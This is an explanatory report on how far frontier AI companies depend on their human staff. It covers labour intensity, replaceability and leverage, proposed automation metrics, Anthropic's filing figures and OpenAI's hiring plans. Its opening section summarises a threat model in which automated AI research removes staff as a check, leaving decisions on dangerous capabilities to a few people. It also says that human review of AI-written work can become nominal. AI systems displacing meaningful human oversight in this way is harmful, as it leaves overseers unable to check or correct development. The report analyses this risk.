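# Measured signs of falling staff dependence at AI companies, 2024 to 2026

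## What it means for an AI company to depend on its staff, and how that could be measured

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. Their researchers and engineers write software, run experiments on models and decide what to build next. Since about 2024, these companies have passed a growing part of that work to their own models. Several earn more revenue per employee than they used to and report that AI writes much of their new code, and some have cut jobs. These changes have led people to ask about staff dependence, which is how far a company's operation and its leaders' plans require the continued cooperation of its human workers.

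A leader who wants to do something that many people would object to has usually needed many people to carry it out, and those people could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, since a small group with capable enough AI systems would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, officials or engineers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues apply this argument to AI companies in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026). They write that if AI sharply reduces the number of human researchers, decisions to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities could end up with a handful of people who face few internal or external checks. How much of a check staff provide today is a separate question that is harder to measure.

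### Labour intensity, replaceability and leverage

"Dependence on staff" can mean at least three things, which public discussion often confuses. Labour intensity is the amount of human work a company uses per unit of output, such as engineering hours per software release. It is an average over current work, so it does not measure what would happen if people stopped working. Replaceability is how much output a company would keep, and for how long, if a given group of staff stopped working. Staff leverage is the ability of staff to change or block a decision by refusing, leaving or speaking out.

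Labour intensity can fall while replaceability stays the same. Suppose one worker runs a research cycle of ten one-hour steps, which starts with reading earlier results and ends with judging the new ones and choosing what to test next. AI then takes over the first nine steps, does them as well as the worker did, and needs almost no time for them. The worker now finishes a cycle every hour instead of every ten hours, so output per worker has risen tenfold and labour intensity has fallen from ten hours per cycle to one. If the worker leaves, output still falls to zero, as it would have before AI took over those steps.

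Tenfold is the ceiling here. The general rule, known as Amdahl's law, is that if AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

With *p* at 0.9 and *s* very large, the factor approaches 10. If AI needed six minutes for each of its nine steps, the cycle would take 1.9 hours and the gain would be about 5.3. Any time the worker spent checking the AI's work would lower it further. Each additional automated step also raises output by more than the one before. Automating the first of the ten steps raises output by a ninth, while going from eight automated steps to nine doubles it. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) formally models production as a sequence of steps that a firm can leave to people, to people assisted by AI, or to unbroken "chains" of AI steps, and also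 finds that gains rise non-linearly as AI improves.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to explain why companies will want to automate whatever their staff still do. As automation speeds up the other steps, each remaining human step holds up a faster process. The paper cites Anthropic's report that sessions of its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

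A second company is identical except that its AI can also do the tenth step, judging the results, though badly. Every cycle yields something useful when the worker judges the results, but only three in ten do when AI judges them. While the worker stays, the company still uses one hour of labour per cycle and AI still does nine of the ten steps, so an outsider with full access to the accounts and code statistics could not tell the two companies apart. But if the worker leaves, the second company keeps 30% of its output, while the first keeps none.

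Even the 30% is uncertain. Without the worker, the company is no longer limited to one cycle an hour. If computing is cheap enough to run four, it gets 1.2 useful results an hour, more than it had before. This assumes someone or something can pick out the useful results, and judging was the step that AI did badly. Each cycle also builds on the previous choice of experiment, including the poor ones, so a company might keep 30% of its output in the first week and very little by the third month. The definition of replaceability must therefore include a length of time.

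Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2026, proposes names for points along this scale. "Adequacy" is the first point at which removing all the humans from a sector would cut its output by less than 100%. "Parity" comes when removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the humans left. The original ten-step company has not reached adequacy. The company whose AI judges badly has already passed parity, because it would lose 70% of its output without the worker and 90% without the AI. Those losses add up to 160% because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra gives the example of farming, where yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery and would fall by 100% without people. A finding that AI does 90% of the work therefore does not mean that the staff account for the other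 10%.

Cotra thinks AI R&D, the research and engineering a company does to build its next models, has not reached adequacy, because progress would stop within weeks if AI agents had to carry on alone. An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. Cotra is not sure of this judgement, and nobody is likely to test it directly, because no company would hand its research to agents when they could only just manage it.

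Others have tried to measure replaceability by what a company would choose. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Since nobody can observe that choice yet, the group estimates when this milestone will arrive from other quantities, chiefly how much faster engineers work with AI. One of its forecasters estimated that speed-up at 2 times in summer 2026 and guessed that the milestone corresponds to about 20 times. This method infers replaceability from labour intensity, which, as the ten-step example shows, requires assuming that AI will eventually take over the last human task as well. The group makes that assumption openly in its full model. The assumption is reasonable for coding, but less obviously so for deciding what to research.

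### When replaceability becomes leverage

A threat to leave gives staff leverage only if their departure would create a problem that the company cannot solve by other means. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about safety researchers. Those other means include using AI and hiring someone else. If a hundred qualified people would take the ten-step worker's job tomorrow, the worker has little leverage, even though all output stops while the job is vacant.

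For the most specialised staff, that supply has been small. Brookings' *Researchers united* quotes one AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world know how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. It also recalls that when one company's board fired its chief executive, the staff threatened to leave en masse and the chief executive was reinstated. The episode is good evidence that a collective threat to leave can reverse a decision.

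Staff who are hard to replace may still have little influence, however. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* (2026) describes AI staff as irreplaceable for the time being, but also recounts how little two letters achieved. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and over 100 from OpenAI signed a letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Over 600 Google employees signed another asking their chief executive to refuse classified work. The deals went ahead. The signatories had not stopped working, so this is evidence about the effect of speaking out, not of a walkout.

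Employees can also keep some leverage after AI becomes able to do all their tasks, because they still know what the company is doing and can tell a regulator or a journalist. This leverage depends on how many people can see the company's work and whether they understand it. Suppose automation lets a company run the same ten research cycles an hour with ten workers instead of 100. Those ten could still halt the work, and would find it easier to agree among themselves than 100 would. But a leader with a controversial plan would have only ten people to win over, and there would be 90 fewer potential witnesses.

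Staff may also control a necessary step in name only. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes that prediction and argues that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. A reviewer who does so can still hold up the process by refusing to sign, but has no informed reason to refuse.

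### The available indicators

No company publishes a figure for replaceability or leverage. The existing figures come from company accounts, staff records and internal monitoring, and most of them relate to labour intensity.

| Indicator | What it measures | Sense it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per employee | Revenue over a stated period divided by employees on the payroll, contractors excluded | Labour intensity; prices, demand and the use of contractors also move it |
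| Valuation per employee | The price investors put on the company divided by its employees | Labour intensity, weakly, since the price reflects expected profits |
| Code share | The percentage of new code attributed to AI, under the company's own counting rule | Labour intensity of one kind of task |
| Automation levels | How much of a task AI does, from nothing (AL0) through "AI collaborates" (AL3) and "AI leads" (AL4) to full autonomy (AL5) | Labour intensity; replaceability for a task at AL5 |
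| Agent-workdays | Running time of AI agents, in units of eight hours | Labour intensity, weakly, since running time is not output |
| Hiring | The number and kinds of people the company still seeks | Labour intensity; indirectly replaceability, through the roles it cannot yet do without |
| Layoffs | Groups the company has chosen to do without | Replaceability, if output holds up and AI is the reason |
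| Pay | What the company will spend to obtain or keep people | Leverage, and the value of the tasks that people still do |

Pistillo and colleagues also object that code share and agent-workdays measure how much work agents do, that their relation to research progress is uncertain, and that they have reached their upper limits or soon will. A company whose code share has risen from 90% to 95% may have changed a great deal or hardly at all.

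Automation levels are more informative because someone has to assign them task by task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates, from outside the companies, how far current AI automates each of over sixty research tasks, on a scale from 0 to 5. Such ratings can show which tasks still need people, but an average would hide this. In the ten-step example, nine tasks would score 5 and one would score 0, so the average would be 4.5 even though the company would stop without its worker.

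Economists have met the same difficulty in forecasting job losses. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) presents a model in which indices that average the automation risk of separate tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace, because the tasks depend on one another. Task qualities multiply in the model, so ten steps each done at 90% of full quality give about 35% of full output, and a single failed step gives none. Partial automation can therefore raise workers' income. In the ten-step example, it increases what an hour of the worker's time produces from a tenth of a cycle to a whole one. High pay and continued hiring are thus compatible with a steep fall in labour intensity.

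### Capital share and the number of researchers

The most systematic proposal for measuring these things is that of Chan and colleagues, who set out fourteen metrics in March 2026 for the automation of AI R&D and its effects on AI progress and human oversight. One is the capital share of R&D spending, the percentage that goes on computing:

$$\text{capital share} = 100 \times \frac{C}{C + L + O}$$

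Here *C* is what the company spends on computing for R&D, *L* is what it spends on the staff who do the R&D, and *O* is the rest of its R&D budget.

As AI takes over work from people, a company should spend relatively more on computing and less on wages. This would raise its capital share, the percentage of its combined spending on computing and staff that goes to computing. The share is easy to calculate because companies already track both costs, but Chan and colleagues note that larger training runs, changes in the price of computing, and waste also affect it. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $4 billion on research staff, a capital share of 60%. If it adds a $10 billion training run, the share rises to 80% even though AI has replaced nobody. If rivals instead bid up salaries until the same staff cost $8 billion, the share falls to 43%, however much of the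 work AI has taken over. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the share alongside a breakdown of computing by use, which would separate running internal agents from training new models.

The economist Philip Trammell's network-adjusted capital share is a broader variant of the capital share. It would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This comes closer to measuring how replaceable staff are, but it would require data on the labour behind chips and power stations as well as on the company's own wage bill.

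A second metric counts AI researchers by seniority and team. It leaves out product developers and business, marketing and legal staff, because a company's sales force can grow while its research group shrinks. Chan and colleagues would read falling numbers as a sign of automation and as a warning that fewer people remain to oversee the research. But they expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation. The number of researchers could therefore stay high or even grow while people are still needed for a bottleneck such as setting the direction of research, so a steady headcount is weak evidence that little has changed. They would also track how widely performance varies between researchers, since powerful tools could open a large gap between those who use them well and those who do not.

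The measure closest to a test of whether AI can replace staff is an experiment in which people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI attempt the same research tasks. The AI-only results show how much of the work AI can do without people, but only on tasks short and well defined enough for an experiment.

Chan and colleagues do not think any one of their metrics tracks automation reliably, so they recommend using them together to offset their individual weaknesses. Most of the data would come from the companies, which define tasks differently and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, though a company that sells AI agents has a commercial reason to overstate it. Many of the metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues' most serious reservation is that a company could automate nearly all of its research and still be held up by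 a single activity that only people can do. When AI takes over that activity too, progress could accelerate dramatically while the metrics barely move.

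## Anthropic's staff, revenue and wage bill

Outsiders can now calculate revenue per employee more exactly for Anthropic than for any other frontier AI company. Until October 2026 its accounts were private, and estimates of its size came from press reports and executives' remarks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it submitted to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October to sell shares to the public, contained its first public accounts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter figures on 2 November. On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share, with trading to begin the next day.

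Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.286 billion and spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, mainly the computers that train its models and run them for customers. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, also gives computing costs for the first nine months of 2025 and 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

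| | Earlier | Later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | About 940 (end of 2024) | About 5,300 (30 September 2026) | 5.6 times |
| Revenue, first half | $1.163 billion (2025) | $16.286 billion (2026) | 14 times |
| Personnel expenses, first half | About $0.54 billion (2025) | $3.152 billion (2026) | 5.9 times |
| Compute and infrastructure, first nine months | $4.381 billion (2025) | $18.808 billion (2026) | 4.3 times |
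| Revenue per employee, year to 30 September | $1.4 million (2025) | Over $6.6 million (2026) | 4.7 times |

### The wage bill against revenue and against computing

Anthropic reported that personnel expenses rose 486%, which puts them at about $538 million in the first half of 2025. As a share of revenue they fell by more than half:

$$\frac{0.538}{1.163}\approx 46\%\ \text{(2025)} \qquad \frac{3.152}{16.286}\approx 19\%\ \text{(2026)}$$

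Anthropic's personnel expenses grew almost sixfold, but their share of revenue fell because revenue grew fourteenfold. If revenue had grown only as fast as personnel expenses, it would have reached $6.8 billion and the share would have stayed at 46%.

The share fell again in the third quarter. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports employee compensation of $1.7 billion, which is 10% of that quarter's revenue of $16.956 billion. Anthropic also booked about $2 billion in the quarter for a programme that matches its employees' charitable donations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The $1.7 billion cannot include this, because $1.07 billion of it was stock-based pay (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses*). Counting donation matching as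 a staff cost would raise the share to about 22%.

Headcount is also a better measure of growth in the company's use of labour than the wage bill, which overstates it. Of the $2.6 billion increase in the wage bill in the first half, $1.9 billion was stock-based pay and $510 million was cash. Anthropic attributed both to growth in headcount. But companies generally record stock pay at the shares' value when granted, and investors' valuation of Anthropic rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. A new employee who received the same number of shares as an earlier one would have cost the company many times more.

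Anthropic's wage bill looks different when compared with its computing bill instead of its revenue. Chan and colleagues' proposed capital share covers only R&D, but Anthropic's totals include computing used to serve customers, so only a rough company-wide version is possible. In the first half of 2026, computing made up 74% of combined spending on computing and personnel. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives revenue of about 40 cents per dollar of computing for early 2025, and the figure for the first nine months of that year was 58 cents. If the figure for the first half of 2025 was between these two, Anthropic spent $2.0 billion to $2.9 billion on computing in that half, or 79% to 84% of the combined total.

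Over that year, spending on people grew faster than spending on computers. If the company were mainly replacing staff with computers, one would expect the opposite. Computing's share jumped to 85% in the third quarter of 2026, but $5.0 billion of that quarter's computing spending was under short-term contracts, which Anthropic says cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Without that $5.0 billion, the share would again be 74%.

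### Which revenue and which employees

The $6.6 million figure is a year's revenue divided by the headcount on a single day. Anthropic's revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025, of which $2.545 billion came in the first nine months, leaving $2.040 billion for the last quarter. Adding the $33.242 billion from the first nine months of 2026 gives $35.3 billion for the year to September. Dividing that by the headcount of 5,300 gives just under $6.7 million, in line with the published "more than $6.6 million". This counts all 5,300 people as if they had worked there all year, although more than half joined during it.

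Dividing by average headcount would be fairer. That requires the number of staff in September 2025, which can be estimated from the published ratio of $1.4 million in revenue per employee. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written summary of the filing, puts revenue for the whole of 2024 at $386 million. Revenue in the last quarter of 2024 was at most that much, so revenue in the year to September 2025 was between about $2.6 billion and $2.9 billion. Dividing this by the ratio gives roughly 2,000 employees in September 2025, which fits the figure of about 2,300 that Fortune (2025) reported that December. The average of 2,000 and 5,300 is 3,650, which raises revenue per employee to $9.7 million.

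Averaging headcount also raises the earlier ratio, from $1.4 million to around $2 million, so the ratio still grew almost fivefold over the year. The choice of headcount therefore has very little effect on comparisons with Anthropic's own past, though it considerably affects comparisons with slower-growing companies.

The choice of revenue figure matters more. In mid-2026 several websites gave Anthropic's revenue per employee as $9.4 million. ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee* calculated this by dividing run-rate revenue of $47 billion by about 5,000 employees. Run-rate revenue is recent sales scaled up to a full year, and Fortune (2026) had reported the $47 billion for May. Actual revenue in the year to the end of June was $19.7 billion, or $3.9 million per employee with the same headcount.

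| Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2026: $19.7 billion | About 5,000 | $3.9 million |
| May 2026 run-rate: $47 billion | About 5,000 | $9.4 million |
| Year to September 2026: $35.3 billion | 5,300 (closing) | $6.7 million |
| Year to September 2026: $35.3 billion | About 3,650 (average) | $9.7 million |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four: $67.8 billion | 5,300 (closing) | $12.8 million |
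| October 2026 run-rate, Sacra's estimate: $80 billion | 5,300 (closing) | $15.1 million |

The ratio had risen by more than half on either method, but comparing June's $9.4 million with October's $6.6 million mixes the two methods and makes it appear to have fallen by a third. The run-rate figure better describes a fast-growing company's current sales, but it assumes that one good month's sales will continue for a year. The staff count of 5,000 used for the June figure is also doubtful. If staff numbers rose evenly from 2,300 in early December to 5,300 at the end of September, the company had about 4,100 people at the start of June, and the run-rate ratio was $11.5 million.

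Lorica notes that 48% of first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the ratio also depends on whether Anthropic counts any fee those companies keep as revenue. If it does, and the fee is 20% (a figure chosen only for illustration), excluding the fee would lower revenue by about a tenth and the September ratio from $6.7 million to $6.0 million, with no change in the work staff do.

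### Splitting the ratio into two parts

Much of what Anthropic sells is computing time on its models, so it helps to split revenue per employee in two. With *R* for revenue, *C* for spending on compute and infrastructure, and *N* for the number of employees:

$$\frac{R}{N}=\frac{R}{C}\times\frac{C}{N}$$

The table applies this to the first nine months of each year, using closing headcount and the estimate of 2,000 employees for September 2025.

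| First nine months | Revenue per dollar of compute | Compute per employee | Revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.58 | $2.2 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $1.77 | $3.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Growth | 3.0 times | 1.6 times | 4.9 times |

Most of the increase came from revenue per dollar of compute. This could have risen because customers used capacity that had been idle, a larger share of computing went to paying customers instead of training, models needed less computing per answer, or chips became cheaper. Staff may have caused some of these changes, with or without AI's help, but none of the changes requires AI to take over a task that an employee used to do.

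Compute spending per employee is a more direct measure of staff dependence, because a company that hands work to AI agents needs computing power to run them. But it grew by only 60%, and the total does not separate agents working for Anthropic's own staff from servers answering customers. It also rises when computing gets more expensive.

From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, Anthropic's computing costs grew 78% while its revenue grew 47%, so revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72. After paying for computing, Anthropic had about $6.0 billion left in the second quarter and $7.1 billion in the third, an increase of 18%. If it hired at an even pace, its staff grew by about a fifth over the same three months. Revenue per employee would then have risen by about a fifth, but revenue per employee after computing costs, which is closer to what the staff themselves add, would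 have stayed roughly flat.

### Growth that replaces nobody

Suppose a company of 100 people trains a model and sells $100 million of access to it. The next year it sells three times as much access and rents three times as many servers. Revenue per employee rises from $1 million to $3 million, even though the same people do the same work in the same way.

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that its customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. According to Sacra, 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges, so a customer that uses Claude for more tasks pays more without Anthropic having to make a new sale. Some of those customers may be using Claude to replace their own programmers or clerks, which would raise Anthropic's revenue per employee even though the automation happened at another company.

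Prices also affect revenue per employee. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, the same usage would have produced about 3.5% more revenue per employee in the third quarter. A price war could lower the ratio even in a year when AI took over a large part of the staff's work. Lower prices can also raise revenue if customers use much more as a result. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* gives the example of Vercel, which helps developers build websites and offers them Claude through its platform. In July, its customers' use of tokens, the pieces of text AI companies charge for, rose 59% while the average price fell 13.6%, so spending rose 37%.

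Capital is the third influence. A power station has high revenue per employee because it contains a lot of expensive machinery, and Anthropic rents machinery on a similar scale. Its commitments for future computing and infrastructure come to about $895.4 billion, or $169 million for each current employee, spread over roughly two decades. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So investors' money has mostly not paid for the growth so far, but without it suppliers would hardly sign such contracts with a company of 5,300 people.

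### Nvidia, Apple, Google and Meta

Anthropic's revenue per employee is high even among technology companies. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) compares ten large US media and technology firms and ranks the chip designer Nvidia first at $7.2 million per employee, Anthropic second at $6.6 million and the server maker Supermicro third at $5.6 million. It divides each company's revenue over the latest twelve months by the headcount in its last annual report. For an established company that is still hiring, that headcount can be most of a year out of date, which makes its ratio look higher. Anthropic's revenue and headcount figures run to the same date, so it may compare somewhat better with Nvidia than the ranking suggests.

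The other large companies have much lower revenue per employee. Apple's is about $2.5 million and Google's about $2.1 million, by ontargetish's figures. Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, divided by its roughly 74,000 employees, is $2.2 million each. All three employ many people in businesses unlike Anthropic's, such as Apple's shops.

Supermicro's place near the top shows a weakness of the measure, since few people would conclude that the company has automated its workforce. It builds servers around expensive chips, and much of what its customers pay goes to the chipmakers. Anthropic likewise spent 57 cents of every dollar it earned in the first nine months of 2026 on compute and infrastructure.

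Before Anthropic published its accounts, Epoch AI made a similar comparison, which also used prospectuses to work out revenue per employee at Nvidia, Google, Apple and Meta when they went public. Google's 2004 prospectus gave revenue of $962 million for the previous year and about 1,900 employees, or $0.5 million per employee. Facebook, now Meta, listed in 2012 with revenue of $3.7 billion for the previous year and 3,200 employees, or $1.2 million per employee. Anthropic's ratio when it came to market was more than five times Facebook's. Inflation explains only a small part of the gap, but Anthropic was also a much larger business by then. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) compares Anthropic with Google at similar revenue, which is more informative. Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, six times as many as Anthropic.

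Epoch AI calls its ratios approximate. Anthropic and OpenAI had released revenue and staff counts only occasionally and for different dates, so Epoch AI assumed that staff had kept growing at the average rate of the previous six months. Headcounts in the press could also be months old. Early figures for Anthropic conflict. Fortune put its staff at around 500 in late 2023, while Contrary Research cites chief executive Dario Amodei saying in November 2024 that the team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. The filing allows a rough check of the growth assumption. If staff had kept growing at the rate of the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic would have had about 5,500 employees in September 2026, close to the actual 5,300.

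Epoch AI also warns that revenue per employee depends heavily on the industry. Financial firms, for example, can earn far more per person than labour-intensive ones. Its figure for Nvidia also varied with the source: $4.4 million in Forbes' data and $5.1 million in the company's annual report.

### Does Anthropic rely less on its staff?

The argument that Anthropic came to depend less on staff rests on its revenue growing much faster than its headcount. In the year to September 2026, revenue grew about twelvefold and staff about 2.6-fold, so the number of staff per dollar of revenue fell. At the previous year's $1.4 million per employee, Anthropic would have needed about 25,000 people to earn $35.3 billion, and it had 5,300. It also had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 a year and about 40 million smaller ones. A conventional company might have needed thousands of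 sales and support staff to serve them.

The 25,000 figure is too generous a comparison, though. In 2025 Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned, and it employed researchers to build products that had yet to sell. A young company's revenue per employee is low because it hires people before it has products to sell, and it rises once those products sell, whether or not AI does any of the work.

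Anthropic's hiring is evidence against falling dependence on staff. Its workforce grew more than fivefold in 21 months. It added about 120 people a month in the first nine months of 2025 and about 275 a month over the following year, while its models were becoming able to do more of its work. Amodei had said in 2024 that the company was deliberately slowing recruitment because "talent density beats talent mass", so it had been willing to limit hiring. Its managers evidently expected the thousands of people they later added to be worth their cost.

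That is good evidence that Anthropic still needs many people, but weaker evidence that its research does, because the 5,300 staff include people in sales, legal and support.

Neither revenue nor headcount measures what would happen if the staff left. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue, which bears on the question more directly. If everyone who develops models left, the existing models could keep earning money for a while, provided someone kept them running. But customers move to newer models quickly, and within a few months many might be buying them from a competitor. It is uncertain how many would leave, since some of that revenue came from customers who switched from an older Claude model only because a newer one was available.

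The share structure described in the filing also gives employees leverage that does not depend on their work. Employees who are not founders are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally choose a majority of the directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees vote with them. The founders would need those votes even if AI were doing all of the employees' work.

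## OpenAI's hiring and the kinds of staff it recruits

In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI would let the company hire more slowly. Less than eight weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce by the end of the year. OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders know its headcount mainly from press reports.

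### Headcount since 2023

OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 late that year, according to The Information. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi last updated on 22 January 2026, gives a headcount of roughly 4,000. The Financial Times reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and a target of about 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Tetley's summary, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (2026). The newspaper cited two unnamed people.

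| Period | Net new staff per month | Growth at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to January 2026 | About 125 | 2.2 times |
| March to December 2026, as planned | About 370 | 2.1 times |

OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach 8,000 employees, according to a Financial Times estimate cited in Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. That rate would add 3,500 people over 285 days, including weekends, and OpenAI would also have to replace anyone who left. Acquisitions could supply some of the growth. In March, OpenAI announced that it would buy two start-ups, Astral and Promptfoo.

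### Altman's remark and the plan for 8,000

At a live-streamed town hall on 26 January 2026, Sam Altman was asked whether AI had changed how OpenAI hires and interviews. He said the company was planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do "so much more with fewer people" (Gairola, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*). IT Brief UK also quotes the second remark.

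In a passage quoted by Futurism, Altman said OpenAI would "hire more slowly but keep hiring". He said companies should not hire "super aggressively", then discover that AI can do much of the work and have an uncomfortable conversation with their staff. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had never before planned to slow the growth of its workforce.

The remark is good evidence of what Altman expected AI to do, but it is weak support for the claim that AI had already reduced OpenAI's need for people. He also had a commercial reason to make it, since OpenAI sells such tools. At the same event, he warned that companies slow to adopt AI would lose out to competitors.

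The plan for 8,000 employees is hard to reconcile with a dramatic slowdown. Percentage growth would barely fall, and the number of people added each month would almost triple. If OpenAI had halved its percentage growth rate in January, it would have ended the year with a little over 6,000.

The newspaper's report may have been wrong. Reuters could not immediately verify it and OpenAI did not immediately comment, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026*. Or Altman may have meant that OpenAI would grow more slowly than it would have without AI, for example to 8,000 people instead of 12,000, and no headcount figure could test that.

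OpenAI's circumstances had also changed between January and March. Futurism linked the slowdown to the company's quarterly losses of billions of dollars. If money was the constraint, it eased on 27 February, when OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). Competition was another reason to hire. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) cites card-payment data suggesting that OpenAI was losing business customers to Anthropic. If funding and competition explain the change, OpenAI's hiring in early 2026 depended more on them than on what its models could do.

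### Did OpenAI keep to the plan?

The March figure of 4,500 still seems to be the latest public count for the whole company, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is on course for 8,000. OpenAI filed for a share sale in June, but the filing is confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Commercial trackers don't help much. Unify's *How Many People Work at OpenAI?* (2026) gave a total of 2,659 employees in April, about 40% below the Financial Times's 4,500, but also listed 5,012 employees in New York, which is more than its own total.

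Hiring continued into the summer. In July OpenAI announced that it would more than triple its Dublin staff to 350, with jobs in research, engineering and business, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). The new Dublin jobs would make up only about 7% of the 3,500 extra people in the plan. Company accounts in Britain give an official count, but only for the local subsidiary, which had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026).

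If OpenAI ends the year well short of 8,000 staff, it may have slowed hiring because of weak sales rather than because AI reduced its need for people. Its run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

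### Where the new jobs are

Most of the new staff were to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI also wanted people for "technical ambassadorship", its term for helping customers use its tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* links much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside a customer's own workflows. Setting up Frontier can require development work at the customer's site, which the software industry calls "forward deployed engineering". OpenAI's *AI Adoption*, a page of company news, lists an October 2026 article on what the term means at OpenAI.

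OpenAI's best-known recruits of 2026 were also a mix of technical and non-technical staff. In *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026*, Haranas (2026) lists ServiceNow's head of marketing, the leader of Google Cloud's partner programmes, a prominent AI researcher from Meta and the creator of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, Dina (2026) reports that in June OpenAI also recruited the researcher Noam Shazeer from Google and appointed Dean Ball, who had worked on the Trump administration's AI plan, to lead a new policy team. News coverage like this favours senior people, so it is weak evidence of the balance between senior and junior hiring.

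*OpenAI hiring trends*, a page on the small job-alert site FirstIn, listed 749 open positions in 33 teams on 21 August 2026. Seven of the ten oldest listings were for software, data or security engineers, although coding is the work that AI companies most often say they have automated. The other three were for a research engineer and two safety researchers, and one of the safety listings had been open for 3.2 years.

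FirstIn suggests that roles usually stay open for a long time because standards are high, pay is unattractive or candidates decline. But OpenAI grew from a few hundred people to about 4,500 while its oldest listing was open, and probably hired safety researchers during that time. Some of its long-open listings are therefore more likely to be standing advertisements, each of which may lead to many hires. The 749 listings could stand for far more than 749 jobs, or for fewer if OpenAI had stopped filling some of them.

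The listings show that OpenAI was still looking for researchers and engineers seven months after Altman's remark, but determining whether it was hiring fewer of them than before would require counts by function over time. There seems to be no public breakdown by seniority for either OpenAI or Anthropic, so a slowdown in junior hiring could have gone unnoticed. This matters because a company that gives its simpler tasks to agents might stop hiring juniors while still competing for experienced people, and its total headcount could keep rising.

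### Why automation and hiring can rise together

When AI makes a piece of work cheaper, a company may want so much more of that work that it needs more people. Suppose a company builds 20 software features a year and each takes an engineer ten weeks, for a total of 200 weeks. If AI cuts the time per feature to five weeks and the company still wants 20, it needs half as many engineers. But if 50 features are now worth building, it needs 250 weeks of work and has to hire.

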